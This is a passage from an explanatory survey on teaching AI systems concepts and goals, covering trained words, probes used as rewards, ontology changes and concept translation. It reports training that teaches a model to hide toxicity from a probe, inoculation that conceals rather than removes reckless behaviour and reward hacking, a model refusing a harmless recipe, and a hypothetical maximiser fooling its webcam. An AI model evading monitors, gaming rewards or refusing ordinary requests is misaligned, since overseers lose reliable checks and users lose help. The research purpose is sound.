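| Plain English instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuning | −16.5% | 60.3% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

The new words outperformed fine-tuning, with only 4,096 trained numbers instead of 3.4 million. The fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, which explains its negative average. Measured by the median, it closed 86.9% of the gap for short answers. Park and colleagues used the same settings for both methods and did not search for the best settings for fine-tuning, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well fine-tuning can work. The plain instruction matched the new word in one case and clearly outperformed it in the other.

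Stronger models may not need a trained word, even when the user has only examples. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested this on five of their seven concepts by putting ten examples of a made-up word in the prompt. Gemma closed 46% of the gap on average, while Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96%, nearly as much as Gemma did with trained words. The coffee owner could probably teach a current model about precious mugs by showing it ten of them, although the model might still learn the colour instead.

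Two experiments used concepts that lacked an English definition. In one, Gemma learned a word for answers that a Gemini model considered more probable than a reference answer. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers met this condition, compared with 28% when it had five examples in the prompt. Gemma thus learned something about the Gemini model's preferences, but no person learned what the preferred answers had in common. In the other experiment, from the position paper, Gemma learned a word for the answers it rated highly itself. It produced effusive prose when asked for an answer that was "extremely" good in this sense, and refused to give a recipe for tiramisu when asked for the opposite. The word helped people notice that Gemma gives refusals low ratings, but its effect on the ratings was modest. The "good" answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 and the others 3.2.

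Another advantage of a trained word is that users can't type it. Developers sometimes have to train on data that contains bad behaviour. In inoculation prompting, they put an instruction such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice" before the bad examples. The model associates the behaviour with the instruction and shows it less often when the instruction is absent, but any user can bring the behaviour back by typing the instruction. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the instruction with a trained word and deleted the word's embedding before deployment. After training Qwen3.6-27B on reckless sports advice, they typed the English instruction and asked unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time if it had been trained with the English instruction, and 0.1% of the time if it had been trained with the new word.

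The same procedure worked for reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success, but it failed for sycophancy and harassment. Some concepts may be harder to tie to a word than others. Africa and Holmes also found that the method hides a behaviour without removing it. An attacker with access to the model's weights could bring back much of the reckless advice in two of the three models they tested.

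### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, taught concepts in the other direction, from a machine to people, using chess puzzles instead of words. The difficulty was finding concepts in AlphaZero that players didn't already know. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from its network, even though it had never seen a human game.

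AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the continuation it judged best and several that it judged worse, and recorded the network's activations after each move. They then looked for a list of weights v that scored the best continuation above the others throughout:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

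Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the better and worse continuations. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small sets most of the weights to zero, so each concept depends on few activations. In practice, the condition needs a small margin, because otherwise setting every weight to zero would satisfy it. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

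This produces many candidates, some of which apply to only one position. To test whether a candidate was teachable, Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which it explained AlphaZero's choice. They picked an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. If the concept is useful, training on these positions should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

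The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers passed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and found the main directions of variation in the activations for each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it more accurately than the human ones, regardless of how many directions were used. This eliminated 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. The filter uses recorded games as a stand-in for human knowledge, so an idea that players know but rarely get to use could pass as new.

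Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never received a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
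|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Their results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Each stage had only about four puzzles per concept, so one lucky answer can decide whether a concept appears to have been learned. Schut and colleagues present the study only as a proof of concept.

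Seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may also have taught the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players at this level already look for such moves. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle the question. Schut and colleagues made that comparison only for the earlier version of AlphaZero.

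It is also unclear what the players learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakens the black king's position, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, it moves its queen to prepare an unusual pawn sacrifice next to its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that the common element is not obvious. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, so people may be able to learn part of a machine's concept from examples before anyone can put it into words. That is enough to play better chess, but a player who can't describe the concept would have trouble using it to state a goal.

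### Attaching the goal to an internal feature

If a robot's vision network has an internal feature whose value rises when the cup is near electronics, an engineer can put that value directly into the reward, without the owner having to find a word for the feature or the robot having to explain it. Engineers usually read such a feature with a probe, a small classifier like the one in TCAV.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a language model presents as fact. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT using web search, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores supplied most of the reward for reinforcement learning.

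The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from successful retractions and corrections, and 35 from inserting those retractions and corrections into the text as Gemma wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's hallucinations by roughly 31%, so much of the gain did not depend on the new reward. The trained model made as many claims as the original and did about as well on standard tests. Computing the rewards cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

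When the probes were used to pick the best of Gemma's 256 attempts at a correction, the chosen attempts also succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those picked using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The probes had the advantage of training on Gemini's verdicts, but they could learn from them only because Gemma's activations already contained the relevant information. This is another reason not to assume that a model's self-reports include all the information it has.

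Internal features can also correct a reward that mixes wanted and unwanted concepts. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, subtract the score of the unwanted concept:

r′ = r − λ · s

Suppose the reward r is the sum of an answer's accuracy and its flattery. Answer A scores 1 for accuracy and 2 for flattery, and answer B scores 2 and 0, so A wins 3 to 2. If s measures flattery and λ = 1, subtracting λs from r makes B win 2 to 1. A negative λ would strengthen a concept instead. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by planting traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. Subtracting the score substantially reduced the traits, though by different amounts. The calculation assumes that the concepts are independent. If the feature for flattery also responds to ordinary warmth, the correction will make the model less warm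 too. *SAEPO* (2026) uses internal features at a finer scale, to decide which tokens in an answer should get credit for the result.

#### Why training can spoil the measure

A probe learns the correlation between a feature and a concept in one network, at one time, on one set of examples. Training against the probe can break that correlation. Suppose a network has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and a probe detects toxic text by reading h₁. Training that penalises h₁ may teach the network to write less toxic text, or it may teach the network to carry the same information in h₂, so that the probe's reading falls to zero while the text stays as toxic as before. Both changes reduce the penalty equally, so training will favour whichever is easier. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target.

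Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tested two ways of training Gemma-3-1B against such a probe. In the first, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and the replies that the probe scored least and most toxic became the chosen and rejected answers. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. With a classifier that used the text instead of the activations, the share fell to 11%, but the same classifier also measured the results, which gave that method an advantage. The probe remained accurate after training, ranking a toxic reply above a harmless one about 98% of the time.

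In the second method, the probe's reading was part of the training objective, so each update could directly change the activations to lower that reading. This time the probe became slightly less accurate than after ordinary training (94–96% instead of 97%), while new probes trained afterwards still reached 96–97%. Wehner and Fritz interpret this as partial evasion, in which the activations still contained the information about toxicity but the original probe detected it less reliably. The benefit was also small, with 35% toxic replies instead of 38% after training on toxic comments. Each result comes from a single run of a very small model, so the differences could be partly noise.

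Prasad and colleagues took the activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model couldn't raise its reward by rearranging its own activations. It could still learn to write text that the probe scores wrongly. In the hallucination experiment, learning to make better corrections was apparently easier than learning to write such text, but Prasad and colleagues warn that this might change with more training.

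## What happens to a goal when the system's model of the world changes?

Prasad and colleagues could read their probes from a frozen copy of the model, but freezing doesn't work for a system that is meant to keep learning. Such a system may replace its whole description of the world with a better one, and its goal may refer to things missing from the new description. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

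### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on an AI alignment website founded by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the standard illustration. It describes a machine with unlimited computing power that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. A simple way to define this goal is to maximize the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, but the programmers may be wrong about what carbon is or unable to find carbon in the machine's model of the world.

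The second difficulty arises for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that could predict its sensory input from its actions. One of these programs may predict a webcam's output perfectly and contain a detailed model of the atoms in the room. The programmers know what the program's output means because it has to match the webcam's, but they have no general rule for working out how many diamonds there are from the rest of the program.

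The machine's designers could instead restrict it to hypotheses in a format they understand. Suppose they know about atoms but not nuclei, so every hypothesis describes a universe of indivisible atoms, with carbon labelled as type 6. The goal function measures diamond by counting the type-6 atoms attached to exactly four others. The machine then does experiments that reveal nuclear physics, which none of its hypotheses describes directly. The simplest hypothesis that still fits the data is that a giant computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the machine's webcam. The machine would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer, and nobody can predict what it would do in ours.

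A person in the same position would conclude that carbon atoms are the ones with six protons in the nucleus, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding. It requires more than physics, because a machine that knows about neutrons will also find carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds. Whether carbon-14 diamonds count depends on what the goal was for. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person when everyone agrees on the facts about its brain.

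Stuart Armstrong, in *How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading*, concludes that the simple version of the problem has no solution. Suppose a system has learned from examples that carbon-12 diamonds are good, and that other arrangements of carbon-12 and all other elements are bad. It then encounters carbon-13. Treating it like carbon-12 fits all the examples, and so does treating it like another element. About 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, so if the system treats it like another element, about 5% of the atoms inside a natural diamond would no longer count, because either the atom or one of its four neighbours is carbon-13. A maximiser would then have a reason to separate isotopes, which a jeweller would find absurd. Armstrong proposes looking beyond the goal itself. If the diamonds are for wedding rings, carbon-13 is fine, while an owner obsessed with purity might exclude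 it.

A comment on the Arbital page objects that the diamond example creates the difficulty by leading people to write the goal directly into a model of the world. A system that learned what "programmer" means from experience could use the same mechanism to work out what it means under new physics. This is a good objection to the version with type-6 atoms. Today's language models have a record of how people extended the word "diamond" after discovering isotopes. But no such record exists for discoveries people haven't made, and in those cases the examples may fit several extensions equally well, as in Armstrong's case.

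The problem can also arise without new physics. According to Arbital, a system will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers what lies beneath quarks, and a goal tied to the old representation would then fail too.

### A map from the new model to the old one

De Blanc proposed a method for small models. The old model O₀ has a list of possible states, and the utility function U gives each one a value. The new model O₁ has a different list. De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state j, the probability φᵢⱼ that it corresponds to old state i. The new utility function is U∘φ, which means translating a state first and then valuing it:

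(U∘φ)(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ · U(i)

If a new state corresponds to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and to one worth nothing with probability 0.2, its value is 8.

The map φ should depend only on how the two models work, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in these names, φ should pair each state with its counterpart, and if they also differ slightly in how they work, φ should come close to that pairing.

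De Blanc turns these requirements into a calculation by adding a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. (It need not be an exact inverse.) Each model can then simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent translates its state into the old model, applies the old model's rules and translates the result back. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ contain the probabilities that action x leads from one state to another, and A₀ and A₁ the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. Good maps make these approximations as close as possible:

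T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ  and  T₀ˣ ≈ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹

A₁ ≈ A₀φ  and  A₀ ≈ A₁φ⁻¹

The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q gives less probability to what happens under P. If an outcome is certain under P, the divergence is 1 bit when Q gives it a probability of one half and 2 bits when Q gives it a quarter. The best pair of maps minimises the total:

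Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which doesn't match the description in the text.)

#### The corridor

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

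A program searched for the two maps by starting from random values and making small improvements. The best result of ten runs matched the new end cells with the old end cells, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle cell corresponded to the old second cell with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The table shows what this map does to de Blanc's goal and to two others.

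| Goal in the old corridor | Values of the four old cells | Values of the five new cells |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand anywhere but the ends | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Stand in the second cell | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0 |

The first goal still applies, as most people would expect. De Blanc mentions a less plausible reading, in which the agent should stop one cell short of the end because the corridor is longer than it thought. The second goal also still applies, because every way of translating the middle cell gives an inner cell.

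The third goal has no clear translation. The old second cell was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, the second cell is one step from the left end, but the middle cell is the one two steps from the right end. The second cell is correct if the owner wanted the agent near a light switch by the left-hand door, and the middle cell is correct if the agent was supposed to stay two steps away from someone at the right-hand door. The formula assigns the highest utility to the second cell and about half as much to the middle cell. An agent that maximises this utility would go to the second cell and stay there, with no sign that its goal had become ambiguous.

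The map is also a worse fit than it looks. By de Blanc's figures, an agent that starts in the new middle cell has only a 28% chance of returning to it when its state is translated into the other model and back, although de Blanc observes that this round trip nearly recovers the original state. An agent that moves right from the middle cell should reach the fourth cell, but the prediction made through the old model gives this only a 36% chance and gives the right end a 50% chance.

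De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. The search found several local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small change could improve, and different pairs could give the agent different goals. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors, actions and length of time step, and it works only for models with finitely many states. Each map between two million-state models would have a trillion entries.

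The requirement that only the workings of the models matter creates another limit. Suppose the old model contains two states that differ only in whether a distant stranger is happy, and the difference affects nothing the agent can see or do. Swapping the two states in φ leaves the total error unchanged. If the original goal was to make the stranger happy, the method is therefore as likely to reverse that goal as to preserve it.

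### Values that depend on things nobody observes

Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are mostly about latent variables, the quantities that people use to explain what they observe but don't observe directly. Trees, cars and other people's feelings are latent variables, since the eye receives only light. People want their friends to be happy, not just to smile convincingly. They also care about the happiness of people they will never meet, so they may never find out whether what they value has happened.

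A person's values take the variables of their own model of the world as input, but those variables may not exist in a more accurate model. This makes it hard to say what an AI system should aim for. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The person wants the ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, no state of the world counts as success or failure. A system that adopts the person's model will predict badly wherever that model is wrong, but if it uses a better one, the person's values may have no input. Wentworth calls the task of finding what such variables correspond to, if anything, the pointers problem.

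Learning from feedback doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines a system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if they notice news reports of mass graves, but they overlook killings that don't appear in the pictures. The system may learn that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. It could instead ask people to rank descriptions of its possible actions, but then they would have to predict the consequences. Someone from before modern science couldn't do that for genetic engineering, because their model of the world would have no place for it.

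The problem is usually less hopeless than the ghost example suggests. Wentworth points out that even an alien with a very different model could recognise trees, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. A review published with Wentworth's post describes the problem as very similar to de Blanc's, except that the translation is from a person's model to an AI system's instead of from an agent's old model to its new one. But an AI system has to infer the person's model from what the person does and says, whereas the corridor agent has both models in full.

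In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski gives a more realistic example than ghosts. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI system might model each symptom and the links between them without having a variable for depression. It could then treat the symptoms better than people can, or convince people that depression had been cured. To choose the first, it has to know what people were referring to when they said "depression".

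### Ways to re-express the goal

#### Define it over sensory input

A camera produces the same kind of data whether the system models the world as atoms or as quantum fields, so a goal about camera images never needs translating. However, as Arbital notes, a machine that maximised webcam images of diamonds could build a device that holds pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam instead of making diamonds. De Blanc rejects the approach for the same reason.

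Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its observations, and then calculate utility from that model. The agent then gains nothing by fooling the camera, because its model includes the fooled camera and the missing diamonds. But Hibbard acknowledges that the designer must write the goal as a specification to match against structures in a model the agent hasn't learned yet. Removing the incentive to fool the camera is a good reason to accept this translation problem, but the proposal doesn't solve it.

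#### Keep the human model

The system could leave the person's concepts as they are and use its better knowledge only to serve them. The machine that believed in indivisible atoms shows what happens if the human model also limits what the system can believe. The review of Wentworth's post suggests a looser version, in which the human model is an outline with many details left open. Each detailed hypothesis comes with a map ι from its states to the states of the outline, and its reward is r∘ι, where r is the person's reward for each state of the outline. This has the same form as de Blanc's U∘φ. If the outline includes hard, clear stones but not what they are made of, hypotheses with and without nuclei can both fit it. An outline that includes ghosts is less helpful, because every hypothesis must then specify the state of the ghosts.

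*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) argues for starting from human concepts. An agent should assign values to events it can think about, such as "there is a diamond in the box", rather than to complete physical descriptions of the universe. Tables and quarks are then equally valid concepts, and an agent that learns about quarks doesn't lose its concept of tables. The values only have to be consistent, which means that the value of an event must equal the probability-weighted average of the values of the ways it could happen.

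But consistency doesn't determine how the agent should value the new cases. Suppose a diamond is worth 10, and the agent learns that one diamond in ten contains a rare isotope. It could value both kinds at 10, or the ordinary kind at 11.1 and the rare kind at 0, since the average would still be about 10 (0.9 × 11.1). Similarly, according to a review on the same page, the proposal only hints at a solution because it doesn't explain how the agent should revise its values as it learns.

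Demski's 2021 post adds a way for people to benefit from a model they don't understand. A patient may trust a psychiatrist to judge depression better than the patient can, because of the psychiatrist's training and results. Similarly, a system could use whichever model people believe would most accurately track the things they care about. This approach seems right for depression, where people can check whether patients recover. But it depends on people being good judges of expertise, and it can't help with ghosts, since people who believe in ghosts may trust a fraudulent medium.

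#### Re-derive the concept from its role

When physicists found that heat consisted of the disordered motion of particles, they identified heat with that motion rather than concluding that heat was unreal, because the motion melts ice and flows from hot things to cold ones. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends the same default for values. If something valuable turns out to consist of certain parts, the agent should value those parts in that arrangement. Arbital presents this as advice about what to value, not as a fact, because an agent that stopped caring about warmth after such a discovery would be just as consistent.

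In the simplest cases, the new model has one obvious counterpart to the old concept. Arbital describes a harder case, in which someone values "heat" and has always counted both fireplaces and chilli peppers as hot. In physics these are two different properties, so the person has to decide whether to keep valuing both.

A concept can also play several roles that lead to different results when the system's model changes. In a University of Tartu philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) imagines a medieval machine that eradicates witches because its makers believe that witches cause disease. Suppose the machine then learns what really causes disease. If "witch" means whatever causes disease, the machine should switch to eradicating bacteria and viruses. If it means the kind of person whom neighbours accuse of witchcraft, the goal still requires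 the machine to kill innocent people. The machine can't tell from its new medical knowledge which role mattered, but it can from the makers' reason for wanting the witches gone, so it is much safer to record that reason along with the goal.

#### Stay uncertain, or ask

If several translations of the goal remain possible, the system could keep all of them. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong suggests a conservative mix of the translations when people's preferences don't determine which to use. The system would check with people at first, and continue alone once they could no longer guide it.

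Caution works well when one option satisfies every reading of the goal. A diamond made purely of carbon-12 counts under both readings, so a cautious machine could make only those, though it would have to separate the isotopes. In the corridor, however, no cell is both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. A system that gave the two readings equal weight would be indifferent between the second and middle cells, and one that had to satisfy both would have no acceptable cell. If the goal were to avoid the old second cell, perhaps because of a hole in the floor, a cautious agent would avoid both cells and could never cross the corridor.

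Arbital favours asking the programmers over optimising a mixture of the candidates, especially when the candidates call for different plans. Asking "Do you mean one step from the left or two from the right?" would resolve the corridor case. Arbital also warns that a change of model could affect the concept of a programmer. A machine that defines its programmers as things made of indivisible atoms will find none once it learns that atoms can be divided. This is a serious problem for a handwritten definition, but less so for a system that learned to recognise people from experience. More often, the difficulty will be that people don't know the answer. In Demski's version of the ghost example, a family has built its whole morality around pleasing its ancestors' ghosts. If its members learned that there were no ghosts, they would eventually settle on new values, but they wouldn't trust their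 first reaction and would want help to think it through.

### One problem or several

These responses succeed and fail on different examples, which supports Pärnpuu's main claim that the term "ontology identification" covers several problems of differing difficulty. The table lists five of them and what Pärnpuu thinks a system would need for each.

| Kind of change | Example | What the system needs |
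|---|---|---|
| One term replaces another | Heat becomes molecular motion | A law that links the two terms |
| One concept has many physical forms | Pain in different brains | More observations, and often an understanding of the theory |
| The new theory has no matching concept | Mass in Newton's physics and in Einstein's | An understanding of both theories |
| The surroundings grow or shrink | A city's helper robot learns astronomy | A check on whether the new context matters to the goal |
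| Society changes what a word covers | "Person" once excluded slaves | Evidence from language and behaviour |

Pärnpuu considers the third kind the hardest, because no logical rule connects the old concepts to the new ones. But a difficult change of theory doesn't always make a goal difficult to translate. The difficulty depends on whether the two models differ in the cases the goal covers. At 100 kilometres an hour, Newton's and Einstein's formulas for a parcel's momentum differ by less than one part in a hundred trillion, so "deliver the heaviest parcel first" means the same thing in practice under both theories. "Treat every person fairly", however, can become contentious without any change in physics.

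In the astronomy example, a goal goes wrong even though all its terms keep their meaning. A robot that drives people to work because this helps the economy might learn how large the universe is and conclude that one journey makes no measurable difference. Pärnpuu suggests simulating the goal under the old and new models and keeping the model that gives the higher success rate. This could work for a program that imitates human writing and learns about punctuation, because similarity to human text remains a fixed measure of success. It is riskier for the driving robot, because its measure of success has changed.

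In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong places changes of surroundings and changes of ontology on a continuum, and says that some of these changes have one clear extrapolation while others have several. Pärnpuu's categories are compatible with this continuum, since Pärnpuu expects most real cases to mix several categories and leaves open whether one method might eventually cover them all.

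A failure that is hard to detect may be worse than a dramatic one. Pärnpuu reproduces a ranking that Armstrong published in 2011, in which a system that can no longer understand the world at all poses no danger. A system whose goal has become completely scrambled is very dangerous if it can still act on that goal, but people may notice the change. Armstrong rated a goal with a lot of noise added as most dangerous, because the change is difficult to detect.

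## When can one set of concepts be translated into another?

De Blanc's method always returns a map between two models, even when no map fits well. To translate a goal reliably from one model to the other, a person needs to know when a good translation exists. Some philosophers have argued that concepts from different systems may have no translation at all, or that no evidence could show which translation is right.

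### Why translation might fail

Quine's "gavagai" example concerned a single word, but he made a similar point about whole theories. Two theories can make exactly the same predictions while giving completely different accounts of what explains the observations.

Suppose half of all patients sleep badly, half eat badly, and 90% have either both symptoms or neither. One doctor believes that bad sleep causes bad eating, and a second believes the reverse. A third believes that a hidden condition causes both, and that each symptom matches it about 95% of the time. All three predict the same frequency for each combination of symptoms, so records of only these two symptoms can't show who is right, however many patients they cover. Their explanations don't translate into one another either. The first doctor's explanation depends on whether a patient sleeps badly and the second's on whether the patient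 eats badly, and knowing one leaves an average of 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other.

Another argument starts from the idea that a concept gets its meaning from the other concepts in its system. The word "mutton", for example, doesn't cover living sheep or cooked pig partly because English also has "sheep" and "pork". The historian of science Thomas Kuhn applied this idea to phlogiston, a substance that earlier chemists used to explain burning. He argued that Lavoisier's theory of oxygen has no equivalent for phlogiston, so a chemist trained in that theory has to learn the whole older theory to understand the concept.

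The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore called this view translation holism and thought its consequences were absurd. It implies that two people could never share a thought about the colour red, because no two people have all the same beliefs. The natural reply is that concepts only need to be similar. Fodor objected that this is circular, because we can't count how many beliefs two people share about George Washington unless we can already tell when their beliefs are the same.

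### Matching concepts by their relations

Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, answered Fodor with an algorithm. Its only input is a table for each system listing the distance between every pair of concepts, with similar concepts closer together. It uses no concept names or information about the outside world.

The algorithm gives every possible pair of concepts, one from each system, a strength C between 0 and 1, starting near 0.5. The evidence for matching concept q with concept x is:

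R(q, x) = Σ exp(−|D(q, r) − D(x, y)|) · C(r, y) / (min(m, n) − 1)

D is the distance between two concepts in the same system, m and n are the numbers of concepts in the two systems, and the sum covers all other pairs (r, y). Suppose an English speaker puts "cat" at distance 2 from "dog" and 7 from "shark", and a German speaker puts "Katze" at distance 2 from "Hund" and 7 from "Hai". The distance from "cat" to "dog" equals the distance from "Katze" to "Hund", so the exponential is 1. The distances from "cat" to "dog" and from "Katze" to "Hai" differ by 5, so the exponential is only about 0.007. As the match between "dog" and "Hund" gets stronger, it adds more support to the match between "cat" and "Katze". A match also weakens if either of its concepts matches strongly with a different concept.

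To test the algorithm, Goldstone and Rogosky placed concepts at random points on a plane, copied them, and moved each copy slightly. When the typical shift was 0.3%, the algorithm matched every concept correctly in fewer than half of the trials with three concepts, 74% of those with five, and 92% of those with 15. A larger system has more concepts to mismatch, but each concept also has more relations that identify it. With a typical shift of 0.6%, the algorithm matched all 15 concepts in 17% of trials, whereas random guessing would succeed less than once in a trillion tries.

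The two systems didn't need to share all their concepts. In one example, Joan and John both know about mushrooms, fungi and spores, but only Joan knows about truffles and only John knows about morels. In a simulation of this kind, the algorithm matched the three shared concepts and left the other two unmatched.

Telling the algorithm one correct match also helped it match the other concepts. With 15 concepts and the larger shift, it got 31% of matches right without help. Correcting one match without affecting the rest would have raised this to at most 35.6%, but the hint raised it much further. A person and a robot that can both point at a laptop may therefore find it easier to match their other concepts.

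The algorithm avoids the circularity Fodor alleged, because it finds matches without assuming that any concept or belief is the same in both systems. The results are weaker evidence that translation works in practice, because the second system was a nearly perfect copy of the first, and even a shift of 0.6% prevented most complete translations. Relations also can't distinguish two concepts if swapping them leaves every distance unchanged. Goldstone and Rogosky acknowledge that a match between two people's concepts doesn't show what either concept refers to in the world.

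### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for a condition that guarantees a translation. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

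The condition combines two properties:

- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each observable is enough to work out the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed motions of the molecules in two well-separated regions. The temperature satisfies redundancy because it can be estimated very precisely from either region alone. It also satisfies mediation, since once the temperature is known, the motions in one region give almost no further information about those in the other.

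#### Why the condition works

Suppose Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. Fix one value λ of Bob's latent, and let p be the probability, given λ, that Alice's latent has some value v. Since Λ_A equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), each of these functions also has the value v with probability p, and they always have it together. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given λ, so the probability that both functions equal v is also p · p:

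p = P(f₁(X₁) = v and f₂(X₂) = v | λ) = p · p

Only 0 and 1 satisfy p = p². Each value of Bob's latent therefore makes each value of Alice's either certain or impossible, which means Bob's latent determines Alice's.

Among latents that mediate, only natural latents give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are redundancy. The first two doctors use the two symptoms in this way, and neither symptom determines the other.

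#### A biased coin

Real cases usually satisfy the conditions only approximately. If Bob's latent fails the mediation condition by ε_med bits and Alice's fails the redundancy condition by ε_red bits, then knowing Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, with every bias equally likely beforehand. She records the majority result, heads or tails, in the first batch. The flips are independent once the bias is known, so the bias mediates exactly and ε_med is 0. The majority is nearly redundant, since the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins. A batch of 1,000 flips estimates the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the majority is hard to predict for about 6% of coins,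 each of which has up to 1 bit of uncertainty.

The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the limit is loose but still useful. The translation works in only one direction, because you can't tell from a majority of heads whether the coin lands heads 60% or 90% of the time.

### What the theorem guarantees about a goal

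Suppose a person wants to specify a goal for an AI system. If the person's concept is a natural latent, the system's latents determine it, even if they also contain much more detail. If instead the system's concept is the natural latent, the person's latents determine that concept. This might help the person understand the system, but it doesn't show that the system can represent what the person wants.

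The proof that Bob's latent determines Alice's never assumes that Alice's latent satisfies mediation. The person's concept therefore only has to be recoverable from each of the two observables. It doesn't have to explain everything that links them, though the system's latents do. The majority in Carol's first batch is a concept of this kind.

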